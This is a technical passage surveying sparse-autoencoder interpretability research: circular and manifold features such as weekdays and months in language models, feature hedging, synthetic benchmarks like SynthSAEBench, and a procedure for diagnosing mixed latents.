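The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between the parts that any rotation can achieve. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero for independent variables. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the feature's points $f$ that fit in a narrow band around a line, or around a flat surface in higher dimensions. A high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$ suggest that the feature is irreducible, but neither index has a fixed cutoff.

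### Searching for circles

An SAE with enough latents tends to cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions, because this takes fewer active latents per token than representing it with two axes. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied the two tests to each reconstruction.

They divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups. Three groups showed circles, one each for days, months and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles only for days and months. They don't know whether irreducible features are rare or whether their method misses most of them. The Ising couplings also suggested that directions can be a poor guide to which latents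 belong together.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) instead started from labelled concepts and compared hypotheses about their shapes. For concepts related to time, it found lines and clusters as well as circles, and the shapes were similar across model families.

A model can represent the days of the week in a circle without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Both did much better on months, where Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143.

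To test whether these two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that reads a day's position on the circle from the activation. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

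The plane they had found from SAE latents worked too. On layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the questions. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the SAE plane, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

These interventions are good evidence that the plane carries the information about which day it is, but weaker evidence that the model uses a continuous angle, because each one moved the activation to one of seven standard positions. Engels and colleagues also tried a grid of other positions, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, which has to change in steps.

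### Seven days, three dictionaries

Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and Monday is day 0, then day $d$ is

$$x_d = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right) a_1 + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right) a_2.$$

At least three dictionaries rebuild every day exactly.

| Dictionary | Directions | Average number active | Average L1 norm |
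|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 2 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| The same pair, rotated by 10 degrees | 2 | 2 | 1.27 |
| One direction for each day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows differ in the number of active directions only because Monday lies exactly along $a_1$, and a little noise would remove the difference. The L1 norm varies by less than 1% as the pair rotates, and the kurtosis is 1.5 along every direction in the plane. ICA based on kurtosis therefore can't distinguish one pair from another, just as it can't in the round Gaussian cloud.

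The seven narrow directions need fewer active latents per token but take up more of the dictionary, so an SAE's size and sparsity setting can affect whether it learns a pair or one latent per day. An ordinary SAE needs four latents for either pair, since its latents cannot be negative.

If activations occur only at these seven positions, and each activation may use only one latent, the seven directions are unique, as in the $k = 1$ case of sparse coding. If activations fill the whole circle, the directions are no longer unique, because rotating all seven by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. A single latent also misses 19% of the squared length of an activation halfway between two directions. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on a filled circle, and the latents spread around it with no natural starting point.

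For a filled circle, a method can recover at most the plane. Rotation within the plane is then a harmless ambiguity, like order and scale. It is one possible source of the unstable latents that share a subspace.

### How SAEs represent curved sets

A manifold is a smooth set of points, such as a circle or a curved sheet. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) distinguishes the dimension of the concept from the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains its manifold. A position on a circle takes one number to describe, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. A position on a helix also takes one number, but the helix spans three dimensions.

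*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes two ways an SAE could represent such a set. In subspace capture, a small group of latents spans the subspace, and the same group is active for every point. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the regions barely overlap and "dilution" when many redundant latents cover each region.

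They prove that capture works with an idealised encoder if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary already contains $k$ latents that span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary's coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Neighbouring directions in the seven-day dictionary have a cosine of 0.62, which exceeds the limit, so the theorem does not apply to an SAE that has learned them.

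They then planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. TopK SAEs came closest to capturing them at an intermediate $k$. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when $k$ was smaller, and many redundant latents were active for each point when it was larger.

For the test on a real model, they trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had a $k$ between 64 and 256. They recorded activations for prompts about temperatures, ages, colours, years and other concepts, then counted how many latents it took to rebuild each manifold. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, so they conclude that these SAEs are mostly in the dilution regime.

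Some of the excess is unavoidable because latents cannot be negative, and some may be correct. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active every tenth year, according to the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. The last digit and the decade are independent over a whole century. If the model represents them in separate directions, the year is a separable feature by Engels and colleagues' definition, and an SAE should divide it.

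The individual directions in different SAEs matched only weakly, but the SAEs' codes arranged the points of a given manifold in much the same way. We would expect this if the SAEs covered the same manifold with different sets of directions, but we would also expect it of any accurate SAEs, because a code that reconstructs the activations has to preserve their arrangement.

Newer methods make a block of several directions the basic unit and limit the number of active blocks. Using two directions in one block counts the same as using one, so the limit no longer favors tiling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, for its training objective, every optimal solution recovers the subspace of a multi-dimensional feature. On planted manifolds, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that blocks recovered each manifold faithfully, while a TopK SAE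 explained only about 53% of the variance of each. But *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that this method still tiles manifolds, so making blocks the basic unit doesn't guarantee that training will use them as intended.

### Whether manifolds use up the dictionary

If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by tiling a common manifold more finely, it may do so instead of learning rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

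$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If a feature has a single direction and a fixed strength, its loss $L_i$ drops once, when it gets its first latent, whereas the loss for a manifold may fall gradually as more latents are added. The model assumes that features have perpendicular subspaces and that no two features share a latent, so it does not account for absorption.

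Suppose feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and each feature's loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to feature $i$. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the total number of latents $N$ if $\beta > \alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta < \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, most of the latents went to a single common manifold, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

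Neither exponent is known for a real model. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and their loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, enough for one positive and one negative latent along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the problem, because the circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius.

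The argument may not extend to TopK SAEs. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, where a latent is active if the activation's component along its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. A latent that detects a point at distance 0.5 from the origin must have a threshold below 0.5. At distance 2, that latent is active for every point within 75 degrees of its encoder direction, so it cannot be a narrow tile. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k latents with the largest values. Without bias terms, doubling the activation's length does not change which latents those are, so the tiles can stay narrow at any distance.

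To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues plotted how often latents were active in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Frequency scaled as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, and they took $\alpha$ to be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these exponents give a negative $\alpha$, which would put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Either way, latent frequencies are an uncertain estimate of feature frequencies, because tiling and absorption change how often latents are active.

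They also looked directly for tiling, in which many latents share a low-dimensional manifold. Each of these latents would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with its nearest neighbour, but few latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens.

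This makes dense tiling of circles unlikely in these SAEs. It is weaker evidence against dense tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, because even 1,000 random directions in eight dimensions typically have nearest neighbours with a similarity below 0.9. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

### Circles built from one-dimensional features

A circle can also arise when each day or month has its own one-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct features for individual words. Words that occurred in similar contexts got overlapping directions, because the overlap helped the reconstruction and not just interfered with it. The twelve months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occurred with. A linear readout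 recovered the month features with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

Both accounts predict clusters in calendar order, but they differ about the gaps between the clusters. If the circle represents a continuous quantity, some inputs should produce activations between Tuesday and Wednesday, and moving an activation there should give the model an intermediate value. If each day is a separate feature, the gaps should be mostly empty, and positions within them should have no meaning of their own.

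Engels and colleagues had some evidence for continuity. In Mistral, "very early on Wednesday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, and "very late" shifted it towards Thursday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

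The model did not seem to use these shifts to represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues took sentences that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation halfway towards the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", the prediction changed by one to two hours.

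They also moved the activation around the circle at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28 the change was smoother, probably because activations so close to the output translate almost directly into scores for the next token. A smooth response to a late intervention is therefore weak evidence of a continuous feature.

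The gaps were also nearly empty in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts ending in the name of a day and replaced the name in each with the other six in turn. The context mostly shifted all seven activations together. After they subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation towards the centre, along the line of one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either.

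The days therefore look like seven spokes, and the position along a spoke shows how strongly the model represents that day. Seven spokes are a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, because each spoke is a line and no two are active together. The feature is then reducible, and sparse coding could in principle recover one direction for each day.

Every excerpt in the sample of web text ended in the name of a day, so the sample could not show everything that might lie between the days. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These could be extra spokes or points on a continuum. Part of the step pattern came from the model's scores for the day names, but a weaker pattern remained without them.

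Temperature and colour would test the continuous account more fairly than days of the week, which have only seven values. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving activations along the temperature and colour manifolds changed Llama's output smoothly, but they intervened at layer 19 of 32 and did not try early layers. If an early intervention also changed the output smoothly, and activations from ordinary text filled the gaps along the manifold, a finite set of directions used one at a time could only approximate it. If the output instead changed in steps and the gaps were empty, one direction per step would be enough.

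## Reproducing the failures with known features

When an SAE trained on a language model's activations has mixed or unstable latents, the cause could be a violation of any of several recovery conditions, or the SAE itself. Researchers can narrow down the cause by building synthetic activations from features they chose. They violate one condition by a known amount, train the same kind of SAE, and check whether the same symptoms appear.

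Zhou and Klindt varied the number of active features while keeping the spark condition satisfied, so a unique sparse solution always existed. A supervised method recovered the hidden values almost perfectly at every sparsity level. Unsupervised dictionary learning scored about 0.86 out of 1 with one active feature and considerably lower with more than one. The activations still contained the information, so the decline came from the difficulty of learning the dictionary without labels.

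### Too few latents for correlated features

*Feature Hedging* examines SAEs with fewer latents than features. Its simplest experiment has two features with perpendicular directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with value 1 when active, and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 alone, but a mixture of both features can reduce the reconstruction error.

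Suppose the latent has value 1 when feature 1 is active and 0 otherwise. The squared error is lowest if the SAE outputs the average activation of each group. When feature 1 is inactive, the output is just the decoder bias, so the bias includes feature 2 in proportion to how often it appears without feature 1. When feature 1 is active, the latent's direction $w$ has to supply the difference:

$$w = a_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, a_2.$$

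| Relation between the features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted share of $a_2$ | Result in trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive component of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive component, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative component |

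In the hierarchy, feature 2's component was about a quarter as large as feature 1's. This is slightly more than the formula predicts, probably because the trained latent also had a higher value when feature 2 was active.

A strong L1 penalty helped only with positive correlation, where a mixed latent is also active on inputs that contain feature 2 alone. A hierarchy has no such inputs, and a negative component doesn't make the latent active more often. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features under both positive and negative correlation, so correlation was harmful only when the SAE had too few latents.

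The researchers looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further, along with a copy that lacked the new latents. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new latents represented, their directions should have changed along those of the new latents. They changed more along those directions than along 64 random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero with 65,536.

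Random directions are a lenient control here because the differences between two training runs and the new latents probably both lie mostly in the dimensions where activations vary most. Measuring the changes along 64 unrelated latents from the same SAE would be a stricter control.

Hedging also affects Matryoshka SAEs, because their smallest nested dictionary is a very narrow SAE. Hedging adds some of the child features to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy hierarchy with three equally common children, the two errors almost cancelled when the smaller dictionary's loss had a weight of 0.25. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight balanced the errors for all of them.

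### Pairs of features learned as one latent

An SAE can also combine features even when it has enough latents for all of them. A small experiment used two features of one kind and two of another, such as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one colour and one shape. A network with a two-dimensional hidden layer represented the colours as opposite directions along one axis and the shapes as opposite directions along the other.

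In the first version, colour and shape always had the same strength, so every activation lay on one of four diagonal lines, one for each combination. Most SAE latents pointed along these diagonals. This is the correct sparse answer, since one latent is enough for each activation. Nothing in the data identifies the colours and shapes that the researchers had in mind.

In the second version, the strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. For an activation at position $(x, y)$, the L1 penalty for rebuilding it exactly is $|x| + |y|$ with colour and shape latents, and $\sqrt{2}\max(|x|, |y|)$ with diagonal ones. These penalties average 1 and 0.94 over the square, so the diagonal latents give a lower loss. The original axes can still be identified from the data, because the positions along them are independent and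 non-Gaussian. ICA could therefore find these axes even though the SAEs do not.

The researchers also tried penalising similar latent directions, which didn't help. The four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions, so both sets receive the same penalty.

In the third version, 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The average L1 penalty was 0.63 with colour and shape latents and 0.77 with diagonal ones, so the training objective now favoured the original features. SAEs found these features more often than before, but not reliably. The same failure therefore came from the data in the first version, the training objective in the second and probably the optimiser in the third.

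### A large synthetic benchmark

SynthSAEBench combines several of these difficulties at a more realistic size. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input.

| Property | How the benchmark sets it |
|---|---|
| Directions | Random, then adjusted to reduce overlap; the average cosine with the nearest neighbour is about 0.15 |
| Frequencies | Fall from 40% of inputs for the commonest feature to 0.05% for the rarest |
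| Correlation | A Gaussian variable for each feature, with 25 factors shared among them; a feature switches on when its variable exceeds a threshold |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with four levels, where each parent has four children and at most one of them is active at a time |

The trees contain 10,880 features, and a child can be active only when its parent is. The other 5,504 features do not belong to any hierarchy.

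Apart from the hierarchy, the correlations are weak. The published settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.05 between the Gaussian variables. At +0.05, two features that are each active on 1% of inputs are active together about 1.4 times as often as by chance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations, most SAEs explained more variance, while their F1 scores fell slightly. But a safeguard in the formula keeps the typical correlation below roughly 0.08, so this experiment provides little evidence about strongly correlated features.

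They trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering the features, with an F1 of up to 0.88 for detecting when a feature was active. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a best average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the true directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically, and somewhat worse than the Matryoshka SAEs. For comparison, linear classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels had an average F1 of 0.974.

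Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases overlap, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well. They select latents one at a time, which probably gives them more chances to fit an activation with the wrong latents when many directions overlap.

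*Beyond SAEs* (2026) found the same mismatch in a test with about 12,000 planted directions. In one setting, five SAE designs explained between 41% and 47% of the variance. The ReLU SAE scored 0.55 for recovering the true directions, TopK scored 0.05, and Matching Pursuit, which again had the best reconstruction, scored 0.01. Matryoshka SAEs, the best design on SynthSAEBench, scored only 0.03 here, so the ranking of designs can change with the details of the planted data.

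Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how SAEs are designed and trained, not the hypothesis that features are linear directions. Their results show that poor recovery is weak evidence against linearity, since SAEs also fail when the activations are linear by construction. But the benchmark breaks other conditions for recovering features. The 4,096 most frequent features all belong to the trees, and all but 128 of them are children, whose directions sparsity alone does not determine. Hedging is also likely, because there are four times as many features as latents. Some of the shortfall may come from the data and the dictionary size, and better training alone might not remove it. The classifiers don't rule this out, because they had the true labels.

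It is also hard to know how realistic the settings are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the lengths of the activations to Pythia-160M, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or level of correlation. They estimate that neighbouring directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a space the size of Gemma-2-2B's. However, interference also depends on how many features are active. With random directions and equal strengths, 34 active features in 768 dimensions produce interference of about 21% of one feature's strength, while 200 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions produce about 29%. If Gemma has around 200 active features per token, the benchmark is easier than Gemma in this respect.

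### Correlated concepts in a fixed language model

*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses real activations but controls the text. The researchers used grammar rules to generate 382,884 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the sentences used to train an SAE, without changing the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

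They first measured how strongly the best latent for each concept correlated with that concept. Most methods, including supervised classifiers, did worse once the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences exceeded 0.5, so the SAE objective can't be the only reason. A perfect correlation would make the two concepts impossible to separate without further assumptions, but anything less leaves some sentences that distinguish them.

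Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers needed at least ten latents before the gains from adding more became small.

The researchers then tested control by setting one latent per concept to five times its maximum value. For each concept, they chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on a classifier at the model's last layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in all unrelated ones. Average selectivity for ReLU SAEs was 0.30 on Pythia and 0.25 on Gemma, whether the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9.

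These scores look very low partly because the denominator adds up the changes in all the unrelated values. With eight unrelated values, a selectivity of 0.30 means the intended concept changed 2.4 times as much as the average unrelated one. This is still far from independent control. Correlation in the SAE's training text does not seem to be the main cause, since increasing it made almost no difference.

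The effect of changing two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. The researchers call such latents disjoint and take this as evidence that they act on separate subspaces. It is better evidence that the model's response is nearly linear, because in a linear system the effects of any two changes add up, even if both are in the same direction.

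A latent with the correct direction could also fail the control test. If later layers use the subject area to predict sentiment, changing the subject area will change sentiment too. Independent control therefore depends on how the rest of the model uses a feature, as well as on whether the SAE recovered it.

### A diagnostic procedure

These experiments suggest a way to investigate a symptom in a particular language model:

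1. **Measure** how often the latents are active and how often pairs of them coincide. The full distribution of $\varphi$ matters, because an average can hide a few strong clusters.
2. **Match** these statistics in planted data with the same number of dimensions, and train the same kind of SAE on it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide tools for building such datasets.
3. **Compare the symptoms**, such as absorption or disagreement between seeds, while breaking one condition at a time.
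4. **Change the method and keep the data.** If another method recovers the planted features, the data did not prevent recovery. If the same change removes the symptom in the language model, the original method was at least partly responsible there too.
5. **Change the data and keep the method.** For example, train on text in which two concepts no longer coincide, or remove part of the activation space, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did with dense latents.

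The third step requires measures that detect wrong features, and many common scores do not detect them. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin found that classifiers using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test of removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the SAE's sparse-probing and automated interpretability scores did not change beyond noise.

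The fourth step can help separate causes that all produce mixed latents.

| Cause of the mixing | Effect of a larger dictionary | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Less mixing | Small reduction at most |
| Absorption | More mixing | Less mixing |
| L0 below the true average | Mixing may grow, because the L0 needed also rises | Less mixing |
| Features that always occur together in fixed proportions | No change | No change |

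The weights can also help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging adds the same unwanted feature to a latent's encoder and decoder, while absorption changes the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder.

### When different causes look the same

If planted data reproduces a symptom seen in real data, the proposed cause is sufficient to produce it, but another cause might produce it too. In Plascencia's planted hierarchies, for example, SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. Their latents were typically far from the true features, with a median best cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7. In a language model, such codes could be mistaken for evidence of dense features.

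Data with planted features also contain only the violations that their designers thought to include. SynthSAEBench has no curved features, such as circles, so researchers can't use it to test whether curved features would explain a symptom better than correlation or hierarchy does.

Another difficulty is that the statistics in the first step come from latents, which the SAE may already have distorted. For instance, a researcher who copied the co-occurrence of a latent for dogs and a latent for all other animals would plant two mutually exclusive features and leave out the hierarchy that produced those latents. A better method is to adjust the planted features until an SAE trained on them learns latents with the same statistics as the real ones.

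Even then, a hierarchy and a pair of exclusive features might match equally well, and if the features' strengths are fixed, no test on the activations can distinguish them. If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" vary separately, the researcher could subtract the other latents' contributions on dog tokens and check whether the remainder varies in two dimensions, as it would under a hierarchy, or only one.
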